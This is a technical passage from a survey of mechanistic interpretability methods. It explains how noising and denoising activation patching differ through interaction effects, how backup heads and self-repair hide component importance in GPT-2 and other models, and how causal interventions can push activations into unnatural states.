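| **Bypass clean** | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ |
| **Bypass corrupted** | $Y(a', M(a))$ | $Y(a')$ |

Noising compares the two outputs in the top row, and their difference is the natural indirect effect (NIE). Denoising compares the two in the bottom row, and their difference is the pure indirect effect (PIE):

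$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

The interaction effect (INT) is the gap between the two:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a').$$

Noising therefore measures $\text{PIE} + \text{INT}$, while denoising measures PIE alone. In the denoising run, only the component carries clean information, so any change in the score must come through it. In the noising run, the clean bypass can strengthen or weaken the component's effect, and the measurement includes this interaction.

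In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works for him only in combination with aspirin. Suppose that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. Giving aspirin to the untreated patient then has no effect, so the pure effect through the aspirin is 0. Taking the aspirin away from the treated patient prevents recovery, so the natural effect is 1. The recovery is due entirely to the interaction between the drug and the aspirin, so it makes no sense to ask how much each contributed.

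Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call pure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the later usage of the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, so it is safer to compare formulas than names. The pure effect is only the component's effect when the bypass is corrupted, and a different corrupted prompt can give a different value.

The AND and OR gates show what the sign of the interaction means. With A as the component and B as the rest of the network, the formula becomes $f(1,1) - f(0,1) - f(1,0) + f(0,0)$:

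$$\text{AND: } 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1, \qquad \text{OR: } 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1.$$

A positive interaction means the component has more effect when the rest of the network is clean, and a negative interaction means it has less, for example because another part of the network can perform the same function.

### When the interaction is small

Three things limit the size of the interaction: how far the corruption moves the component's output, how far it moves the bypass, and how curved the later computation is. Write $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ for the two changes, and $\Psi(z)$ for the score as a function of the residual stream $z$ that the component writes to. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

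$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max_{z \in P} \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|,$$

where $P$ is the parallelogram whose corners are the values of the stream in the four runs, and $\|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$ is the strongest curvature of the score in any direction at $z$.

A one-dimensional example shows why the changes multiply. Suppose the stream is 0 in the corrupted run, the clean component adds $m$, the clean bypass adds $b$, and the score is the square of the stream. The score is then $(m+b)^2$ with both changes, $b^2$ with only the bypass, $m^2$ with only the component, and 0 with neither. The interaction is $(m+b)^2 - b^2 - m^2 = 2mb$, which is the product of the two changes and the second derivative of the square, 2.

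The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass has the same value on both prompts. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes on the score add, as they do when the later computation is linear over the parallelogram.

How closely noising and denoising agree depends heavily on the choice of corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by each method and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996. On the name task, it was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it inserted three unrelated names. The rankings disagreed even more in some larger models. With unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and on the Greater-Than task it fell to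 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. At correlations this low, researchers using the two methods will report almost unrelated sets of important heads.

Interactions are much less of a problem in networks compiled from programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 programs compiled with Tracr, and in 99 of them the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so an interaction can arise only if an operation combines the patched variable with something else that the corruption changed. A discovery method can therefore do well on most compiled networks without being tested on the interactions that cause errors in trained ones.

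### What each direction misses in the name circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all the heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts. Head 9.9 (often written L9H9) is one of the name movers, which copy the right name into the output. Putting its clean output into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. The interaction was −2.281, so noising gave

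$$2.575 - 2.281 = 0.294,$$

and the head dropped to 12th place. The table compares it with four other heads. Ranks are out of 144, from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Group | Pure effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
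| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Noising underrates heads whose work other heads can do. It even makes head 9.6, the second most helpful head by denoising, look like one of the most harmful. Noising also underrates the four backup heads that behave most like name movers, which rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

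Denoising misses most of the heads that prepare information for other heads. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 does by denoising. These heads signal that "John" has appeared before. In the corrupted run, the sentence might be about Lucy, Tom and Anna, so a signal about a repeated name can't help the network choose Mary over John. A name mover's clean output already contains "Mary", so it works even in that sentence.

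Choosing more similar prompts reduces the interaction but does not solve the problem. If the corruption only swaps the two names, both prompts contain a repeated name, so heads that signal the repetition change little. Noising and denoising then nearly agree, but none of the four induction heads, including head 5.5, ranks in the top 26 under noising.

These effects are averages over very different sentences. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean. The ranking of heads on a single sentence may therefore differ considerably from the table's.

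### Patching a group

Ablating many heads together, as in a circuit test, adds interactions between the ablated components themselves. If $E(A)$ is the drop in score from noising a group $A$, then for two groups

$$E(A \cup B) = E(A) + E(B) + X(A, B),$$

where $X$ is the cross-interaction.

This formula helps explain why ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small does less harm than ablating the name circuit alone. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If the effects added up, ablating all the heads would lower it by 6.19. The actual drop was 3.68, so the cross-interaction is about −2.5.

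The same 118 heads thus have opposite effects in the two settings, so no single number can describe their contribution. Ablating them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, which means they help the network choose the right name. But ablating them after the circuit has been removed raises it by about 1.08, so in that setting they were pushing the network towards the wrong name. On 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating all the heads did less harm than ablating the circuit alone.

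Ablating two components together can also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the Greater-Than task, ablating MLP layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. This excess suggests that the two layers partly do the same job. Earlier work described most early MLP layers as a chain in which each layer relies on those before it. In a simple chain, the joint effect should be smaller than the sum, because ablating one layer would already remove part of the next layer's contribution.

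A cross-interaction has the opposite sign to a single component's interaction with the rest of the network. For example, a backup component interacts negatively with the rest of the network, because its effect is smaller when everything else is clean. Its cross-interaction with the component it backs up is positive, because its effect grows when that component is removed.

Three components have four interaction terms, one for each pair and one for the joint effect that the pairs don't account for. In general, $n$ components have $2^n - n - 1$ interaction terms, one for each subset of two or more. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ interaction terms in total. That is too many to measure, and effects measured one head at a time do not determine them.

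Researchers can, however, measure the sum of many interaction terms. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads. The paper proves that the difference between the two effects is exactly the sum of the interactions of every order between the candidate and the primary set. This takes two runs per candidate, however many heads are in the primary set.

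A network can contain a dormant backup head and an irrelevant head that have the same activation and the same gradient, and that both have no effect when ablated alone. Because no score computed from that information can distinguish the two, it is sometimes necessary to ablate each head again after removing the primary heads, which does reveal the difference.

In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues tried to recover the eight known backup heads, starting from the three name movers. Their method scored 0.941 on a measure of ranking quality where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation. When they started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The growth in the backups' effects therefore seems specific to the loss of the name movers. The method needs a primary set of heads to start from, which usually comes from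 an earlier experiment.

### Overdetermined and preempted causes

Philosophers of causation have long used the following example to discuss redundant causes, and Mueller applies it to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone is enough to break it. If both rocks hit at once, the two throws overdetermine the breakage. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, her throw preempts his. In both cases, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. An experimenter who removed one throw at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters.

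Backup heads are the usual example of preemption in a network. Mueller argues that single ablations find the active component and miss its backup. This is right if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. If it makes up for all of it, ablating the active component has no effect either, so single ablations miss both.

One remedy is to stop the backup from responding. In the rock example, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) does the same with attention heads by holding some of the later ones at their clean values during the patch and averaging over different choices of which to hold. Without this step, noising the backup heads as a group had an effect of 0.74, compared with 0.14 for the name movers. With it, the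 name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60.

Overdetermination gives the researcher fewer clues, since nothing indicates which other component to remove first. Mueller therefore recommends testing with both noising and denoising, because denoising can reveal a cause that is sufficient alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies connections by running existing circuit searches in both directions on GPT-2 small. It assigns connections found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates, whose inputs contribute separately.

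On the name task, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. Circuits from the combined search varied less between repeats. A search that only noises needs one connection from each OR gate to produce a faithful circuit, and the order of the search can affect which one it keeps. However, the combined circuits were not clearly more faithful. The sorting works only if the two searches return circuits of similar size; otherwise, some additive connections are put in the wrong class.

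Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually add to each other's effects, so each still has a measurable effect. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) reports a much more extreme case in DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences. Ablating one row of weights in an MLP layer raised the loss by 0.0218, and ablating another by 0.0064. Ablating both raised it by about 2.04, or 72 times the sum. Ablating only one row at a time would have made both look unimportant. The result doesn't show whether the two rows normally work at the same time or one takes over when the other fails, and it concerns DNA, not language.

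### How common strong interactions are

Such extreme cases may be rare, at least between individual neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first-step question, whose answer is "Simba". This usually changed the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then patched each of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

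Few pairs of neurons interacted strongly. Only 4 of 726 pairs exceeded the threshold in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 726 in Llama-3.2-1B and 11 of 660 in Gemma-3-1B. The sum of the neurons' separate effects, multiplied by about 0.8, explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets. The factor is below 1 because a subset's effect was, on average, smaller than that sum, so many small interactions could still matter together. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) similarly found that pairwise interactions between important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B were too inconsistent to improve a ranking of neurons by their separate effects.

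These results are consistent with the large interactions between attention heads. When two components each make a small change to the residual stream, their interaction scales roughly with the product of the two changes, so it shrinks faster than their separate effects as the changes get smaller. We should therefore expect the effects of individual neurons to combine more additively than those of whole heads.

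Yavuz also found redundancy that doesn't require interaction. In 17 of the 28 questions where patching all 12 neurons reversed the model's preference, two non-overlapping subsets could each reverse it. Suppose the model prefers "Scar" by 2 logits and the 12 neurons can shift the difference by 5. Two separate subsets that each shift it by 2.5 are then both sufficient, even if all effects are additive. Such alternatives were more common when the initial preference was weak (13 of 15 cases) than when it was strong (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Whether an answer is overdetermined can therefore depend on whether the researcher scores the answer or the logit difference.

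Researchers can also misread the direction of an interaction. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports ablating three internal features at a time in a model of individual cells. The joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1% of 5,000 measurements and larger in 0.14%. The paper presents this as redundancy, but an AND gate would give the same pattern, because ablating either input already reduces the output from 1 to 0 and ablating both reduces it no further. When one component truly backs up another, the joint effect is larger than the sum, because the large loss occurs only when both are ablated.

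Ignoring interactions may do little harm when the goal is to find a circuit. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a search that scores whole sets of heads and compared it with ranking heads by their individual noising effects. They scored the circuits on necessity, faithfulness and specificity, each with a maximum of 1, across 15 combinations of model and task. With one setting per model, the search averaged 0.65, 0.59 and 0.48, while the ranking averaged 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47. Tuning the search for each task raised its averages to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54. The clearest gain was in specificity, so interactions may matter more for separating one task's heads from another's than for finding heads that matter at all.

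### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* for reporting interaction rather than trying to remove it from the measurements, an idea they take from epidemiology. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) compare two ways an exposure can cause disease through damage. Acid reflux inflames the gullet, which can lead to cancer, but in their simplified account the inflammation heals if the reflux stops. This is an interaction, because the damage leads to disease only while the exposure continues. High radiation exposure can damage the reproductive organs and cause infertility even after the exposure ends, which is a pure indirect effect. A doctor who knows which of the two applies knows whether removing the exposure will still help.

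Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose reading a head's interaction effect together with its pure effect. A head with a positive pure effect and a negative interaction, such as 9.9, performs a function that other heads can partly take over. A pure effect near zero with a positive interaction, as in 5.5, suggests that the head has an effect only in the right context. A negative pure effect with a positive interaction, as in 10.7, suggests a harmful head that the rest of the network partly counteracts.

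The measurement needs only two patched runs per component and pair of prompts, instead of the usual one, because all the components share the outputs $Y(a)$ and $Y(a')$. A researcher can specify all the runs in advance, so the experiment can remain static. But the measurement requires a real corrupted prompt. Mean ablation has no equivalent of the denoising run, because an average activation may not correspond to any input.

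An interaction of zero doesn't prove that a component acts alone. In the earlier example, the network outputs 1 only when at least two of its three components are clean. Patching any one of them has no effect in either direction, so the interaction is $0 - 0 = 0$, but noising any two changes the output from 1 to 0. The four outputs show a component's effect only when the other components are all clean or all corrupted, while each component here matters only when one of the other two is clean and the other is corrupted.

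The measure also doesn't identify which other components are responsible. The induction heads and the negative name movers all have positive interactions, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs, which the single-head measurements could not have predicted. Ablating an S-inhibition head makes the induction heads matter less, because they help through that head. It also makes the negative name movers less harmful. Without head 8.6, for example, the effect of head 10.7 goes from −1.25 to −0.62.

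Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check their interpretation of the interactions' signs because Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads' roles. In a new network, the same pattern might mean something else. Even in GPT-2 small, a negative interaction does not reliably indicate that a head is a backup for the name movers. Four of the backup heads closely resemble name movers and have negative interactions, but three of these four have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated. Head 11.2 has almost no interaction, yet ablating the name movers changes its effect from −0.36 to +0.24.

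## How later layers compensate for a removed component

When a researcher ablates a component, every later layer recomputes its output from the altered residual stream, and some of these layers change in ways that partly compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. The backup heads in the name circuit are one example, and self-repair also occurs in many other models and tasks. To quantify it, researchers have to measure two different effects of the same component.

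### Direct and total effect

A component's direct effect is what it writes straight to the output. The final residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can take one component's vector $c$ and calculate how much it adds to the logit of the right answer:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{w \cdot c}{S},$$

where $w$ is the row of the last matrix that belongs to that answer, and $S$ is the factor by which the final normalisation step divides the stream in the undisturbed run. The total effect is the change in the logit when the researcher ablates the component and lets everything after it recompute. (In Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias, "total effect" meant the effect of changing the prompt. Here only the component changes.)

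If nothing later responded to the ablation, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect does. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so the rest of the network made up for 60% of the loss. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, the result would be −0.3, meaning the ablation also made later components work worse.

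The measure works best for components near the output. An early head may contribute almost nothing directly to the answer's logit and still have a large total effect, because later heads need the information it supplies. The gap between its direct and total effects then mostly reflects the disruption to those later heads, which makes any compensation hard to see.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct effect and the effect of ablating it in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and scored the logit of the model's preferred next token. In most layers and on most prompts, ablation lowered this logit by less than the layer's direct effect. They had expected ablation to lower the logit by at least as much, since this might also break later computation.

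Later layers compensated for an ablated attention layer in two ways. First, when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Second, late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the preferred token in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

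At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most closely related to direct effect at layer 23, where a linear fit accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation there came from the MLP layers.

Ablating a layer can leave the output unchanged either because a later layer replaces the missing contribution or because a later layer normally cancels it. Suppose the ablated layer normally adds 2 to the answer's logit. In the first case, the later layer adds 2 only when the earlier layer's 2 is missing, so the total is 2 with or without the ablation. The measured effect is zero even though the ablated layer normally supplies the answer. In the second case, the later layer subtracts whatever the earlier layer added, so the total is 0 with or without the ablation, and the measured effect of zero is a fair measure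 of the ablated layer's net contribution. McGrath and colleagues call this second mechanism "erasure".

### Individual heads, normalisation and neurons

Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads on ordinary text by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. In Pythia-1B, an open model, many heads had a smaller total effect than direct effect, averaged over a million tokens. Heads in the later layers of other model families showed the same pattern.

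Self-repair varies a lot around the averages. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how much the logit would change after ablation. On some tokens, later layers compensated by more than the head had originally contributed, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and examined two of its causes.

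The first is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the step divides by a smaller number and magnifies everything that remains. If $S'$ is the factor after the ablation, and no other component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

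If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, removing it leaves 9.5 before any rescaling. If the removal also shrinks the scaling factor from $S$ to $S'$ so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the remaining 9.5 becomes $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% rescaling has restored 0.19 of the loss. This explains how even heads in a model's last layer can show self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest. They treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating. The replacement value also affects how often the scaling factor shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing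 a helpful head could raise the right answer's logit.

The second cause is erasure by individual neurons. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases tested among the tokens where that head mattered most. The neurons responsible vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

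Attention heads can erase too. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces the behaviour of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers, to a general rule. If earlier layers already predict a word that appears in the text, the head lowers that word's logit. Ablating the heads that predict the word leaves head 10.7 less to suppress, so it lowers the logit by less. This mechanism accounted for 39% of self-repair on a narrow task.

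### Newer and larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separate these sources more exactly in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name on the Mary-and-John task and divided the repair into three parts. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which reduced suppression supplied 0.32, the other heads and MLP layers 0.51, and normalisation the small remainder.

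They then removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each of six Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, which left the logit difference slightly above normal. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it restored only about 0.12. One reason is that the suppressing heads subtract about 1.1 logits in a normal run of the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model has less suppression to release. A component that looks dispensable in a small model may therefore matter in a larger one. The trend also appeared in OPT, another model family, but all this evidence comes from one task.

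Compensation is easy to find in other recent models. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons step by step from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to their value on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much other neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. They fitted a straight line to each:

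$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

If $\text{own} = 0.2$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, for example, the direction contributes −0.3 in a normal run and 0.2 at $\lambda = 0$. The direction opposes the core neurons in the normal run and stops opposing them at $\lambda = 0$, which can look like compensation. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91.

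Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair occurs because ablating a component releases a fixed opposition to it in later layers, rather than because a backup switches on. Their data are evidence against a sudden switch, but a smooth curve could fit the data as well as a straight line. They also chose the directions because of their links to words such as "true" and "false". In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern.

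They attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two percentages are shares of different quantities and come from different experiments. Replacing a whole head's output with one from unrelated text usually shortens the residual stream, whereas swapping in a neuron's value from a matched statement need not.

Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports that models for tabular data often recover over later layers when a layer is skipped, repeated or swapped. One of them, TabPFN 2.5, typically did not recover from disturbances to its earliest layers.

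### Why networks compensate

An early explanation was dropout, a training method that switches off random units and so favors networks that still work without them. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) suggests dropout as one reason why self-repair of head 9.9 grew when researchers trained GPT-2 further on the name task. But dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, because McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. They speculate that training itself might occasionally break a component and so have a similar effect.

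Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that many layers do the same kind of work, each reducing the error that remains in a running prediction. If one head fails to copy a name, the signal that a name is needed stays in the residual stream, where a later head can act on it. In support of this, they found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names on some ordinary text, and also when given the input that the name movers normally receive. As evidence against it, later layers don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or previous-token heads, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal.

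Self-repair may also be a by-product of corrections that layers make in every run. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compares what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was absent early in pretraining and appeared later. The correction grew and shrank with the previous layer's output, so ablating a layer should weaken the correction that follows it. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2, where self-repair is best documented, was one of the two families without the pattern.

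### Compensation without learning

The later layers compensate within the same forward pass because removing the component changes their input. The weights stay fixed, so no learning is involved, and running the ablated network repeatedly would not improve it.

Unlike a network with fixed weights, a brain can adjust over days to the loss of a region. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied Nif, a region of the zebra finch brain that sends input to HVC, which is thought to set the timing of song. When they silenced Nif with a drug, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. When they destroyed Nif permanently, the birds first sang two days later, and their songs were close to normal without any practice.

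Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds where the damage was nearly complete, HVC activity dropped at once, then returned to its normal pattern during song over the following days. The song recovered its earlier form by the second day. A simulation in which HVC neurons gradually adjusted their own excitability reproduced the recovery, though other mechanisms might also do so. The researchers concluded that HVC needs Nif's input in the short term to keep working but does not get the song from it.

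Recovery can take much longer when the damage is in HVC itself. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of its inhibitory neurons, and the song took 30 to 90 days to return.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the finch experiments with self-repair, since in both cases the measured effect depends on the target and on how the rest of the system responds. But sudden silencing made Nif look more important for song than it is, while self-repair makes a network component look less important than it is. An ablation can also disturb later layers, as silencing Nif disturbed HVC, and a network with fixed weights does not recover from that disturbance. The closest equivalent to the birds' recovery would be further training after the ablation.

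### Planning for self-repair

A small ablation effect therefore shows only that the network can produce nearly the same score without the component on the inputs tested. The component may still be important in a normal run, and the effect doesn't reveal its role there.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is tolerable when the aim is to find a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if self-repair hides much of their effect. Components near the cut-off for inclusion are easier to misjudge, because the amount of self-repair differs between them.

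A researcher can also limit self-repair by freezing later components at their clean values during the ablation. Freezing all of them, including the normalisation factor, leaves only the ablated component's direct effect on the output. This removes the compensation, but it also removes every effect the component has through other components, so the S-inhibition heads would look nearly useless.

Researchers can measure how much the suspected backup heads restored in response to the removal by freezing only those heads. Gupta and colleagues chose these heads on 1,000 prompts and then ran the fixed experiment on 2,000 new ones. The table shows the drop in logit difference for three of their six models.

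| Model | Direct contribution removed | Drop, nothing frozen | Drop, backups frozen | Drop, backups and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Backup heads still reduce the damage in the largest model, where freezing them raises the drop from 0.58 to 0.88. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, freezing both groups makes the drop twice the contribution removed. Unfrozen components can add to the damage, so partial freezing doesn't recover the direct effect.

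Another method is to ablate the likely backups together with the component. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. A joint ablation tests whether the network needs the group, but it doesn't show how much each member contributes. It also requires a list of likely backups, which usually comes from earlier experiments. Gong and colleagues' method for finding backups works well on the name circuit, but its rankings agreed only weakly with the repair measured by freezing across four kinds of head (average rank correlation 0.12).

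Joint ablation can also reveal compensation inside a single attention head, which freezing later layers would miss. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that splits its attention equally between two words that each have the value 1 and gives none to a third word with the value 0, so its output is 1. Attention weights must sum to one, so removing the score for either of the first two words shifts all the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores shifts the weight to the third word, and the output falls to 0.

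Reporting the direct effect beside the total effect is the precaution that takes the least compute, since it requires no further ablations. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests backup or erasure. The clean run can help distinguish the two, because it shows whether later components already counteract the component when nothing is ablated. A small direct effect with a large total effect suggests that the component acts through other components. If both effects are small, the component may be irrelevant or a dormant backup.

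## Interventions that put the network in unnatural states

Freezing some layers or removing several heads at once can leave a network in a state that no prompt would ever produce, and so can simpler interventions. Anyone who treats the result as evidence of how the network normally works assumes that it could reach that state without intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, point out that researchers often don't test this assumption, even in experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

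If the assumption is wrong, an intervention can produce the predicted output through a mechanism the network never uses on real inputs. This is easy to miss because the output matches the hypothesis.

### How far interventions move activations

Even swapping values between two natural activations can create an unnatural one. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first neuron's value from (1, 0) with the second neuron's value from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that a convex set of activations (one without dents or holes) avoids this problem only if it is a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes, which means that the values one neuron can take don't depend on the values of the others.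 Patching a whole attention head avoids the problem inside the head, but the sum of its output and the rest of the residual stream may still be a state that later layers don't naturally receive.

They also measured the effect of three common methods in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first is mean-difference patching, a form of steering. The second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to describe an activation as a combination of a few features and then rebuild it from them. The third swaps a learned subspace between two inputs.

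For each altered vector, Grant and colleagues identified a natural vector that it was meant to imitate. They compared the natural and altered sets using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance you would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. As a baseline, they calculated the same distance between two sets of natural vectors. The distance exceeded the baseline for all three methods. The altered vectors therefore differ from natural ones, but conclusions drawn from these methods may still be correct.

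### Harmless and harmful divergence

Some unnatural changes have no effect on later computation. If the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and $v$ is a vector for which $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.$$

Changing a layer's activations by a vector in the nullspace of the next weight matrix $W$ is harmless because $W$ maps that vector to zero, so the change never reaches later layers. A change that does reach later layers can also be harmless. Suppose those layers use only the sign of one variable, whose size grows with a second variable. Swapping the first variable between two inputs can then produce a combination of sizes that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same as long as the sign does.

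A harmful change activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Their example is a layer with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network classifies an input as A if the sum of the three outputs is above zero. There are two natural inputs from each class, A and B, and the researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the mean difference between the classes.

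| Input to the layer | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| First natural A | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First B, shifted | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

The first shifted input counts as A only through the third unit, which is never active on a natural input. The intervention still looks like a complete success, because both shifted inputs count as A.

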